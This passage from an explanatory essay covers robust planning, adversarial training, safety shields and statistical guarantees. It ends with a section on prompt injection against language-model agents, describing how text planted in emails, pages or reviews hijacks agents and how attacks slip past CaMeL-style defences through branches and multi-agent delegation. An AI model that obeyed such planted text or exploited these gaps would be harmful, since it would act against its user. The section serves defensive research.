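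One of Goyal and Grand-Clement's examples is a simulated treatment problem with five states of health, a death state and three drug doses. Lower doses earn higher rewards, and the reward after death is zero. They scaled the returns so that the best ordinary policy, which ignores uncertainty, earns 100 when the estimated probabilities are correct. The adversary could change each factor component, or each transition probability in the s-rectangular set, by at most the deviation shown.

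| Policy and measure | Deviation 0.05 | Deviation 0.07 | Deviation 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor-based policy, expected conditions | 100.00 | 92.92 | 92.92 |
| Factor-based policy, worst case in its own set | 50.26 | 42.29 | 36.56 |
| s-rectangular policy, expected conditions | 91.48 | 91.35 | 89.56 |
| s-rectangular policy, worst case in its own set | 52.09 | 44.39 | 38.69 |

The factor-based policy did better than the s-rectangular policy under expected conditions at every deviation, and also when Goyal and Grand-Clement drew 10,000 sets of transition probabilities at random. With a deviation of 0.05 and independent errors, its average return was 82.08, compared with 74.52 for the s-rectangular policy.

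These results don't measure how much a designer gains by coupling the states, because Goyal and Grand-Clement gave the factor-based and s-rectangular sets different limits on total error. The sets therefore differ in size and shape as well as in coupling. The s-rectangular policy has the higher worst-case return in the table, which would be impossible if the factor-based set were contained in the s-rectangular one.

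Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that when rewards don't depend on the next state, as in this experiment, a factor-based set gives every policy the same worst-case return as the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Whatever the current state, a factor does the most harm by shifting probability towards the next states with the lowest values. The same version of each factor is therefore the most harmful in every state, so requiring the adversary to use one version everywhere doesn't weaken it. The advantage of the factor-based policy must come from the range of probabilities that its set allows for each state and action, and a rectangular set with the same ranges would have produced the same advantage.

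The experiment also measured how much expected return a policy loses by planning for the worst case. At a deviation of 0.05, the ordinary policy's return fell to 45.75 in the worst case of the s-rectangular set. The s-rectangular policy raised this worst-case return by 6.34 but lowered the return under expected conditions by 8.52. The factor-based policy had the same expected and worst-case returns as the ordinary policy at this deviation. In a second example, about when to repair a machine, the factor-based policy was identical to the ordinary one at all three deviations. At a deviation of 0.09, the s-rectangular policy raised the worst-case return by 1.16 but lowered the expected return by 2.19.

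### When the probabilities stop mattering

Many robust methods include every distribution within a certain distance of the estimate P⁰. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖P⁰) = Σ P(s′) log(P(s′)/P⁰(s′)).

The designer picks a radius δ, and the adversary may use any P with a divergence of at most δ. To send the agent to one particular next state with certainty, the adversary needs a radius of log(1/P⁰(s′)), where log is the natural logarithm. Let p be the smallest positive transition probability in the model. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, use this to identify exactly when the probabilities drop out of the problem. If

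δ ≥ log(1/p),

the adversary can force the worst possible next state after every action. The robust Bellman equation then becomes

V(s) = maxₐ {r(s, a) + γ min V(s′)},

where the minimum covers every next state with a positive estimated probability and the reward depends only on s and a. The agent now plans for the worst path, and it makes no difference whether the estimated chance of a disaster on that path was 5 percent or 95 percent.

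For p = 0.05, this happens at a radius of log 20, or about 3. The following figures show how far the adversary can raise a 5 percent chance of failure at smaller radii.

| Radius δ | Highest chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.02 | 10% |
| 0.14 | 20% |
| 0.83 | 50% |
| 2.38 | 90% |
| 3.00 | 100% |

Data would rarely justify such a large radius. If a designer has observed a two-outcome step 100 times, a radius of about 0.02 is enough for roughly 95 percent confidence. A designer who picks a radius of 3 for extra safety discards nearly all the information in those observations.

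The adversary needs a larger radius to force rarer failures, but it can make them far more probable at a much smaller one. At a radius of 3, it can raise a one-in-a-million chance of failure to about 26 percent, and at 13.8 it can make the failure certain. If every route out of the depot includes a small chance that the robot is wrecked, a planner with this larger radius treats a wreck as unavoidable on all of them and keeps the robot at home, which makes its guarantee as vacuous as the parked robot's.

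A large radius doesn't protect against events the designer left out of the model, either. The KL divergence is infinite if P gives any probability to a next state that P⁰ rules out, so the adversary can never use such a state. If the model doesn't include burst pipes, a robot that plans with a radius of 100 is still unprepared for one.

The amount of data a learner needs also changes at the threshold. Wang and colleagues show that for radii from 1 up to the threshold, the required number of samples grows at least in proportion to e^δ/ε², apart from factors that depend on the problem, where ε is the permitted error in the return. At the threshold, the number no longer depends on ε and is roughly proportional to 1/p for each state and action, because the learner only has to see each possible next state once and doesn't have to estimate any probabilities. An outcome with probability 0.05 has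 a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 59 observations.

### Training against a learned adversary

Robots with cameras and many joints have too many states for a table of values, so deep reinforcement learning represents the policy with a neural network. In 2017 Lerrel Pinto and others trained a second network as an adversary that pushed simulated robots in ways that made them fail. Training alternates between the two networks, so the robot practises against disturbances that exploit its current weaknesses.

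Training against a learned adversary is a practical approximation to the robust MDP, but it lacks the robust MDP's guarantee. A robust Bellman equation takes the minimum over the whole uncertainty set, whereas a learned adversary supplies only the attacks it has found, so a robot that withstands all of them may still fail against a better opponent. If the adversary has so much force that it can knock the robot over no matter what the robot does, every policy gets the same low return and training can't improve any of them.

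The designer therefore has to choose how much the adversary may do and how much its attacks should count. One way is to give the worst case a weight w and maximise

(1 − w) × (return under expected conditions) + w × (worst-case return).

In the drug example with a deviation of 0.05, the s-rectangular policy scores higher than the ordinary policy only if w is above 0.57. Another way is to maximise the return under expected conditions while requiring a minimum return in the worst case. In that example, a minimum of 45 would permit the ordinary policy and a minimum of 50 would exclude it. People can discuss this minimum directly, whereas few could say what a weight of 0.57 means for a patient.

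WocaR-RL, which Yongyuan Liang and others introduced in 2022, trains agents to withstand an attacker who can slightly alter their observations. It estimates a lower bound on the agent's return under such attacks and trains the policy to raise both this bound and the return without an attack. It saves computation by not training a separate attacker. It also focuses on making the policy stable in states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the return.

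Time-constrained robust MDPs, proposed by Adil Zouitine and others in 2024, instead restrict how quickly the adversary can change the environment. For instance, if friction can lie between 0.2 and 1.0 but change by at most 0.01 per step, the adversary needs 80 steps to turn the least slippery floor into the most slippery one. A rectangular adversary could do it in one step and reverse it in the next. The slower adversary gives the robot time to notice the change and adjust, so memory becomes useful again. The restriction suits wear, weather and a shifting load, but it excludes sudden changes, such as when a robot drives from carpet onto ice.

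### Adversaries that build the training environment

An adversary can also design whole environments for an agent to practise in, such as mazes. If its only goal is to minimise the agent's reward, it can simply wall off the exit, leaving a maze that no agent can solve or learn from.

In 2020 Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and others proposed an adversary that maximises regret instead. Suppose an agent is learning to solve mazes, and its current returns are as follows.

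| Maze | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hard | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Exit walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises reward picks the maze without an exit, while one that maximises regret picks the hard maze, where the agent has the most to gain. Because regret excludes only losses that no strategy could have avoided, the second adversary would still account for real dangers, such as the hostile street in the earlier delivery example, where the fast route has a regret of 20.

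The best possible return is usually unknown, so their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent on the same mazes and estimates regret as the difference between the two agents' returns. The maze builder and the second agent are trained to increase this difference and the first agent to reduce it, so the builder favours mazes that only the second agent can solve. Dennis and colleagues proved that if all three reach an equilibrium, in which none can do better by changing its strategy alone, the first agent follows a minimax regret policy. In their maze experiments, the reward-minimising adversary did build unsolvable mazes, and agents trained with PAIRED performed better in new mazes.

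The proof doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium, and the estimate can be wrong before it does. If both agents score 0.2 on the hard maze, the estimated regret is zero and the builder gets no reward for using it, although the true regret is 0.6. In 2021 Minqi Jiang and others replaced the learned builder with a search. Their method generates mazes at random, stores those with high estimated regret and trains the agent only on the stored ones. The agent did better on new mazes than one trained on every generated maze, despite learning from fewer.

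Michael Beukman and others showed in 2024 that training can also stall when regret is computed exactly, if the agent lacks information. Suppose two mazes look identical, but the reward is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent has a single attempt. The best it can do is toss a coin, which leaves a regret of 0.5 in each. If its regret on a third, perfectly solvable maze is 0.4, the adversary keeps choosing the first two and the agent never improves on the third. Minimax regret permits this because improving on the third maze would leave the largest regret at 0.5. Beukman and colleagues propose keeping the agent's behaviour fixed where its regret can't fall any further, then minimising the largest regret among the remaining mazes.

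In the same year, Alexander Rutherford and others found that several popular estimates of regret corresponded more closely to how often the agent succeeded than to regret itself. As a result, agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. Their alternative scores a level by

q(1 − q),

where q is the agent's current success rate on it. The score is zero for levels that the agent always or never solves and highest for those it solves half the time. It no longer comes from a worst-case rule, and it ignores a solvable level on which the agent has yet to succeed even once, but it selected more useful training levels than the regret estimates did.

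## What accepting a small risk buys, and what it gives up

A designer can sometimes have both a worst-case guarantee and a good average. In the commuting example from the first section, always cycling guarantees arrival within an hour but takes 12 minutes longer on average than driving. Trying the train first, with the bicycle as a fallback, gives the same guarantee and takes 4.6 minutes longer on average than driving.

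### A time limit and a good average

Bruyère and colleagues call the search for such plans beyond worst-case synthesis. The designer supplies a limit μ, a target average ν and a probabilistic model M of the environment's usual behaviour. The strategy s must satisfy two conditions:

cost(s, e) < μ for every environment strategy e

E_M[cost(s)] < ν.

The first condition applies even to behaviour that M rules out. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013), in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, deliberately allow M to omit such behaviour, because a model of normal conditions may leave out moves that only an opponent would make. An error in M can therefore make the expected average wrong, but the limit still holds.

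Suppose a delivery robot in a hall must reach the top floor in under 8 minutes. A ramp always takes 5. Alternatively, the robot can try the lift. Half the time this gets it to the top in 2 minutes, and otherwise it is back in the hall after 2 minutes. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Unfold the game by making a separate copy of each place for every amount of time that may have passed, and discard the copies that have reached the limit.
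2. Work backwards from the copies in which the robot has arrived, and keep only the moves after which it can still arrive in time whatever the environment does.
3. Add the probabilities from M and find the policy with the lowest average time among the remaining moves.

At the start, step 2 keeps both the ramp and the lift. After one failed attempt at the lift, 2 minutes have passed. If a second attempt also failed, the robot would still be in the hall at 4 minutes and would take the ramp and arrive at 9 minutes, so the algorithm removes the second attempt. The best plan is to try the lift once and take the ramp if that fails, which takes 4.5 minutes on average.

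| Time limit | Attempts at the lift | Longest time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 minutes | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Under 8 minutes | 1 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Under 10 minutes | 2 | 9 | 4.25 |
| Under 12 minutes | 3 | 11 | 4.125 |
| None | Unlimited | Unlimited | 4 |

In this example, each extra two minutes halves the amount the guarantee adds to the average. The robot also needs memory, because its choice in a given hall depends on the time.

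The unfolded game can be very large. For a one-hour limit, the algorithm makes up to 60 copies of each place if the designer measures time in minutes, and up to 3.6 million if the designer uses milliseconds. Bruyère and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm avoids this growth in general.

### A long-run guarantee at almost no cost

A common measure for a machine that runs indefinitely is the mean payoff, its long-run average reward per step. Under this measure, a worst-case guarantee can reduce the expected average very little. Bruyère and colleagues prove this with a strategy that switches between two phases. In the first, the agent follows the policy with the best average for K steps and records its total reward. If the total is positive, it repeats this phase. Otherwise, it follows the best worst-case policy for L steps to make up the loss, then returns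 to the first phase.

Suppose a risky policy normally gains 20 or loses 10 at each step with equal probability, for an average of 5, but an opponent could make it lose 10 every time. A safe policy always earns 1. The designer wants a mean payoff above zero in every case.

With K = 10, the agent can lose at most 100 in the first phase, so 101 safe steps are enough to recover. Under normal conditions, it needs these steps after 17 percent of first phases, which reduces its average to about 2.5. With K = 100, it may need 1,001 safe steps, but only after 0.04 percent of first phases, so its average is about 4.98. As K grows, the probability of a losing phase falls exponentially while the number of recovery steps grows only linearly, so the designer can bring the average as close to 5 as they like by raising K.

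The agent must be able to return to the safe policy after any loss. If the risky policy could wreck the robot, later steps could not make up for it, so the algorithm would have to avoid that part of the game. The guarantee also permits long bad periods. In this example, the agent can be down by 1,000 before it begins to recover, which might bankrupt a small firm. Later work therefore requires a minimum average over stretches of limited length. *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (2025) studies three versions of this requirement, in which the minimum must hold in every run, with probability 1, or with some chosen probability.

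The computational status of mean-payoff games changed in late 2026. Bruyère and colleagues had shown that a polynomial-time algorithm for ordinary mean-payoff games would give one for their combined problem. In October, Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, still described whether mean-payoff games can be solved in polynomial time as a major open question. That same month, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) listed algorithms that take quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

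*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gave a polynomial-time algorithm in November for games with any fixed number of random positions. Games with no random positions are ordinary mean-payoff games, so the combined problem can also be solved in polynomial time. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) lists a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information among that month's results. These results don't make the time-limit problem easier, and a strategy for the mean-payoff problem may still need counters that reach very large numbers.

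Designers can also combine a requirement that must hold in every run with one that must hold with probability 1. For example, a robot must never hit a person, and with probability 1 it must eventually get through a door that opens at random. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) studies these combined requirements when the environment is partly random and partly hostile. Deciding whether a strategy can meet both is coNP-complete, and the strategy may need unlimited memory even when the environment is purely random.

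### When the guarantee takes most of the value

Some guarantees greatly reduce average performance however the designer combines them with average-case goals. *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments* (Almagor and Kupferman, 2016) describes a controller that must replace a battery once during a trip of k steps and can do so only at stations, which appear at random. Replacing the battery at step t scores t/k, because early replacement is wasteful, and passing every station without replacing it scores 0.

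The controller must use the first station to be sure of a positive score, since there may never be another. Suppose the trip has 100 steps and each step has a 0.1 probability of being a station. The first station then comes at about step 10, for an average score of 0.10. A controller that ignores stations during the first half and uses the next one averages about 0.59, and it fails to find a station on only about one trip in 200. For much longer trips, the first controller's average score approaches 0 and the second's approaches one half.

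If a missed station means a short wait for a tow truck, the second controller is clearly better. If it means a medical device stops working, the designer would have to weigh one failure in 200 against the batteries saved.

### Designing from random samples

In the battery example, the probabilities are known. When a designer has only samples of the environment, the scenario approach can turn them into a guarantee. The designer draws N situations at random and picks the best design that works in all of them. The guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − δ, the design fails in at most a share ε of all situations.

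Suppose the designer sets the robot's fixed following distance to the longest stopping distance in N independent trials. If more than 1 percent of stops were longer than this, all N trials must have missed the longest 1 percent of stops, which has a probability of at most 0.99^N. With N = 299, this is just under 5 percent.

With n adjustable numbers in the design, at most n of the samples determine the best choice, and the others act as a test of it. Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013), in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*, give the corresponding bound. It is enough to choose N so that

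Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ, summed from i = 0 to n − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N samples. Formentin, Dabbene and colleagues (2014), in *Scenario optimization with certificates and applications to anti-windup design*, quote a simpler condition that asks for somewhat more samples:

N ≥ (e / (ε(e − 1))) × (ln(1/δ) + n − 1),

where e is about 2.718. For a controller with ten adjustable numbers, a failure rate of at most 1 percent and confidence of 99.9999 percent, this gives 3,610 samples. The exact bound needs about 3,260.

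Higher confidence requires few extra samples. Under the simpler formula, making δ ten times smaller adds only about 364 samples, but making ε ten times smaller raises the total to about 36,100. The number of uncertain quantities in the environment doesn't appear in the formula, so a robot with 50 uncertain friction coefficients needs no more samples than a robot with one.

Like conformal calibration, the proof requires independent samples from the distribution the system will face. It also requires a convex problem, which roughly means that a blend of two acceptable designs is acceptable too. Many control problems can take this form, but training a neural network can't.

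Formentin and colleagues extended the method to problems in which some variables are used only to prove that the design works. They let each sampled situation have its own proof, whereas the usual method looks for one proof that covers them all. This makes the design less conservative. It also requires no additional samples, because only the variables that describe the controller count towards n.

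The bound on a scenario design limits how often the design fails but not how badly, so the design isn't an approximate worst-case design. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues found no clear connection between the sampled solution and one that works in every situation. They did bound the difference between the optimal values of the sampled and worst-case problems, but the number of samples this takes can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain quantities. If each quantity has ten distinguishable levels, six quantities have a million combinations, and any one of them may be the worst.

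### Shields with a permitted risk

A shield is a safety filter that engineers compute from a model of the environment. An absolute shield blocks every action after which the environment could force a failure, however unlikely that is. A probabilistic shield instead calculates the risk of action a in state s:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Here V(s′) is the lowest probability of failure the agent can achieve from the next state, or 1 if the failure has already happened. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a limit the designer chooses.

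A simplified example shows how the limit affects what a robot may do. The robot moves along a lane beside a pit, and at each move it slips one cell towards the pit with probability 0.05. Whenever it doesn't slip, it returns to its lane. If the lane is d cells from the pit, the robot therefore falls in only if it slips d times in a row. We can take the risk of a move to be the probability that it starts such a run, which is 0.05ᵈ.

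| Distance of the lane | Risk of one move | 1% limit | 0.1% limit | Absolute shield | Chance of falling in 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 5% | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Nearly 100% |
| 2 cells | 0.25% | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | 91% |
| 3 cells | 0.0125% | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | 11% |
| 4 cells | 0.0006% | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | 0.6% |

The absolute shield blocks every lane, because any number of slips in a row is possible. The 1 percent limit leaves the robot room to work, but it applies to each move separately, so the robot in the second lane will probably fall during a long shift. A designer who accepts a 1 percent risk must specify whether that is per action, per delivery or per year.

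*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a shield that limits the total risk of a run. The agent can take that risk in a few moves or spread it over many. One test used a version of Pac-Man with a limit of 1 percent over 1,000 steps. If the agent spread the risk evenly, it could take a risk of about one in 100,000 at each step.

A fixed limit can also leave the agent with no permitted action, for example if the safest available action has a risk of 2 percent and the limit is 1 percent. To avoid this, the shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), by Nils Jansen and others, blocks actions based on how their risk compares with that of the safest one available. If the designer permits twice the lowest risk, the agent may take actions with a risk of up to 4 percent. The shield always permits the safest action, so the agent can always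 act, but the shield no longer guarantees a low risk. In Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse, agents with such a shield learned from far fewer attempts than agents without one.

Absolute shields can help learning too, if the model leaves the agent enough safe actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests both absolute shields and shields that accept a small risk in small grid worlds. In one with lava, risk limits of 1 percent and 0.1 percent kept the agent at different minimum distances from the lava. In another, the shield permitted no risk, even if the opponent was hostile. The agent could concentrate on its task because it didn't have to learn by trial and error how to avoid the opponent. In the lane example, the same rule would leave the robot with nothing to do.

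### Collision avoidance in the air

Aviation has adopted ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system designed from a probabilistic model. Its predecessor, TCAS, which airliners have carried for decades, projects the paths of nearby aircraft and applies hand-written rules to decide when to tell a pilot to climb or descend. Mykel Kochenderfer and others at MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed the logic of ACAS X with funding from the US Federal Aviation Administration.

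They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process. The state includes the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds and the time until the aircraft pass each other. The model assigns probabilities to what the other aircraft may do and how quickly the pilot will respond. It assigns a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and a small penalty to each alert. A computer works backwards from the end of the encounter to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in every state, and stores it in a table that the aircraft's computer consults in flight.

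Suppose a near collision is counted as 10,000 times as bad as an alert. The system then issues an alert when doing so lowers the probability of a near collision by more than one in 10,000. A system that assumed the worst possible manoeuvre by the other pilot would alert almost every time two aircraft passed fairly close together, and pilots might learn to ignore it. In simulated encounters, ACAS X gave fewer alerts than TCAS and also had fewer near collisions. Fewer alerts don't necessarily mean less protection, because an alert can come at the wrong time or point the pilot in the wrong direction.

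Worst-case proofs are still useful for checking such a system. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and others worked out the conditions under which each piece of advice provably prevents a collision, given stated limits on how the aircraft move. They compared these conditions with an ACAS X table and found states in which the table's advice did not meet them. Engineers can examine those states individually, even if they are too rare to appear in ordinary simulations.

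### When conditions change

A probabilistic guarantee depends on the distribution of conditions used to calculate it. Suppose a robot fails on 0.5 percent of deliveries in dry weather and 5.5 percent in wet weather. If one test day in ten is wet, its average failure rate is 1 percent. In a winter with six wet days in ten, the rate rises to 3.5 percent, although the robot hasn't changed.

A designer can allow for limited changes of this kind. If no situation becomes more than c times as likely as it was in testing, the failure rate can't rise by more than a factor of c. Wet days have become six times as likely, so the designer could have promised a failure rate of at most 6 percent. But if it never snowed during testing, no finite c allows for snow, and the test results don't limit the failure rate.

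An opponent can change the distribution deliberately. Suppose the robot's following distance is too short for 1 percent of stops, all of them sudden stops on a wet slope. Someone who discovers this can stop suddenly in front of the robot on a wet slope every time, which raises the failure rate to 100 percent. The original samples may have been independent and the calculation correct, but the opponent's choices don't come from the distribution that was sampled. A successful attack is also more damaging than a random failure, because the attacker can repeat it and tell others how to do it.

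A worst-case guarantee avoids this problem only inside the set it covers. Chen and colleagues compared two controllers and showed that the one with the proof can fail more often overall if the set is badly chosen.

### Three million trials without a failure

Rare failures are also hard to measure. If a system fails with probability p, the chance of no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer who has seen none can therefore reject, with 95 percent confidence, any p for which

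(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05.

Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the largest remaining value of p is about 3/n. After 300 successful deliveries, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. To lower this bound to one in a million, the robot needs about three million deliveries without a failure. If one delivery fails, the bound becomes about 4.7/n, and the robot needs about 4.7 million deliveries.

A robot that makes 100 deliveries a day would need 82 years to make three million. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need 30 days, but those deliveries would all take place in the same month, with the same software, so they would be far from independent. If the engineers change the software, the earlier deliveries are not direct evidence about the new version.

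Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the same calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. Road accidents in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need to drive 275 million miles without a death.

Simulation makes millions of trials practical, but the bound then applies to the simulator. If real pedestrians sometimes walk backwards and simulated ones never do, three million simulated successes provide no evidence about that case. A proof can cover a one-in-a-million event as easily as a common one, but the engineer still needs evidence that its assumptions hold. If those assumptions concern the public, that evidence has to come from observation too.

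### Which guarantee is worth its price

Suppose a guarantee lowers average performance by c per run and prevents a failure that would otherwise occur with probability p and cost L. It is worth having if

pL > c.

For the commuter, c is 4.6 minutes, the extra time the train plan takes compared with the car. If the car is late one day in ten, the train plan adds 46 minutes of travel for each late arrival it avoids, which is reasonable before an important meeting. If the car is late one day in 100, the train plan adds over seven and a half hours for each late arrival it avoids, and most people would take the car.

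Accepting the risk is the better choice when the designer can measure p, nobody is trying to raise it, and the loss is bounded. For example, a few thousand samples are enough to design a warehouse robot that drops 1 percent of its parcels, and its operator will notice quickly if the rate changes. Accepting the risk may also be the only choice, since a worst-case guarantee may not exist or may require the robot to stay still.

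The worst-case guarantee is the better choice when an opponent can search for failures, because the probability of failure per run, p, then depends on the opponent's skill, and past trials are a poor guide to it. The guarantee is also better when a single failure would be so costly that the acceptable p is too small to measure. If a failure would cost 100 million and a proof costs 10 per run, the proof is worthwhile whenever p exceeds one in ten million. Showing by trials that p is lower than that would take about 30 million runs without a failure.

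A system often needs both, as the commuter does. A delivery robot's designer can require a proof that the robot always stops before hitting anyone who moves no faster than a stated speed, and accept that 2 percent of parcels arrive late. The speed limit can come from measurements of how fast people run, and the proof then covers every way a person could move within that limit, even if they are trying to be hit.

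## Language-model agents that treat every input as hostile

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action, such as opening a web page, running a command or sending an email. Much of what the agent reads comes from people its user has never met. Anyone who can write a product review, an email or a shared file can put an instruction in it, and the agent may follow that instruction as if the user had given it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

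A language-model agent can mistake fetched text for an order because that text and the user's request both reach the model as words, and nothing reliably marks which words are orders. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this attribution confusion. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), OWASP, an organisation that ranks software security risks, considers prompt injection the most significant risk for such agents.

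Worst-case planning is well justified for language-model agents because attackers search for text that misleads them and can reuse whatever works. Passing a fixed set of tests is therefore weak evidence of safety. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in its tests without any added defence. The paper warns against calling the model immune, however, because attackers who adapted their attempts had succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition.

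### How CaMeL plans before it reads

Edoardo Debenedetti and others introduced CaMeL in 2025 to give a guarantee that holds whatever the outside text contains. It develops an idea of the programmer Simon Willison, who proposed in 2023 that one model should plan and a separate one should read. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in the team's chat channel and tell him that the meeting is at 3 pm. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

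1. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message.
2. Ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program. It passes the channel's text to a second model, which has no tools. This model returns an address, which the interpreter stores in a variable that the planning model never sees.
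3. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so Bob's address carries the label of the channel.
4. Before each tool call, a rule checks the labels and allows or denies the call. For example, one rule lets the agent change a password only if the new password came from the user.

Let u be the user's request and e everything that outside sources return. The program then satisfies

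∀e: calls(plan(u), e) ∈ paths(plan(u)).

Outside text can never add an action that the planning model did not write into the program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity.

Splitting the agent into two models makes the labels useful. In an ordinary agent, one model reads everything, so anything it writes afterwards may depend on a stranger's text. A rule that requires trusted data would then always deny the call, as Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found with their mathematical model of such agents in *The LLMbda Calculus*. They proved that, for programs that track labels correctly, changing untrusted data cannot affect any value that tests as trusted. But CaMeL's own interpreter misses some dependencies, so a value may keep a trusted label when it shouldn't.

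The guarantee also assumes that the user's request is safe. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) consider this a serious gap, since people can be tricked into entering harmful text themselves. The guarantee doesn't protect the agent's judgements either. If a user asks for the best of ten hotels, the agent has to read the hotels' descriptions, and a dishonest description can influence the ranking without adding any action to the plan.

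CaMeL's rules can only deny a tool call, so an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check that can also require progress, for example that the agent eventually resolves or escalates every security ticket it opens. The check translates the program into a finite-state machine and tests it against temporal-logic formulas before any tool runs. It caught all seven faulty plans in one test, whereas a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. For this test, Nikolaou and colleagues deliberately chose requirements that CaMeL's rules can't naturally express.

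### Harmless tasks that a fixed plan cannot finish

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, has 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel applications. Tallam and Miller report that an agent using the CaMeL defense completes 67 percent of them. A later version of the CaMeL paper reports 77 percent, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent.

The results depend heavily on the model. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and no attacks, it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 others, the plan ran but didn't do what the user wanted. The rules blocked another 17 harmless tasks, and probably most of the remaining nine. In the example above, a rule against sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources would stop the message to Bob.

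Peters-Gill and colleagues switched the rules off to measure the effect of fixed planning alone. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the agent had committed to a plan before it saw the data.

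Much of this loss of usefulness doesn't show up in AgentDojo, since only six of its tasks require the agent to change its plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 60 tasks that all require it. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a lamp, and only the checkout page reveals that the shop has emailed a code the buyer must enter. An ordinary agent reads the page and fetches the code, but CaMeL's program can't do so unless the planning model included that step beforehand. With all four models in the main comparison, no attack on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed none of the 60 tasks.

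Like an attack, a request on a checkout page is an instruction from outside, but Li and colleagues argue that most such instructions are harmless and help the agent finish its task. Whether the agent should follow one depends on where it appears, because a request in a shop's official checkout form deserves more trust than the same words in a customer review.

A planning model can prepare for surprises by writing branches into the program, such as "if the page asks for a code, look for it in the inbox". Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, did this for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Their plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected agent completed 28 percent on a single attempt and 57 percent in at least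 one of five attempts.

Branches also let outside text influence what the program does. A misleading page can make the reading model return false information, which leads the program to take a branch the attacker prefers. The attacker still can't add an action to the plan, but a plan with a branch for every eventuality may already contain a harmful one. Foerster and colleagues tried two extra checks against this, and attacks got past both.

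### Several protected agents together

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one agent delegates work to another. Each agent trusts its user's instructions, but if that user is another agent, the instructions may include text from a third party. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this problem affects every hierarchy of two or more agents in which some tool returns untrusted data. Each agent meets its own guarantee but the system as a whole fails, as with the robot and the motorised door that had badly written contracts.

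The proposed remedy is to send instructions and outside data through separate channels and keep the labels attached. Across five models, attacks succeeded on average in 12.9 percent of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2 percent when each agent had its own CaMeL, and in none with the separate channels. The channels also lowered the agents' success rate on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

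### Giving the agent less to do

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so they ask what narrower agents can do safely. They describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

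| Design | What untrusted text can still affect | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Choose from a fixed list of actions | Nothing, if the agent never sees the results | Reacting to results |
| Plan, then execute | Details of planned actions, such as an email's wording | Choosing steps in light of results |
| Read each document separately | The result for that document | Tasks that it can't divide this way |
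| Separate planner and reader | Values the planner handles without seeing | Plans that depend on those values |
| Write a program, then run it (CaMeL) | Values and the choice of branch | Steps the program doesn't include |
| Delete the user's prompt before replying | The first action, but not the reply | Replies that use the prompt's wording |

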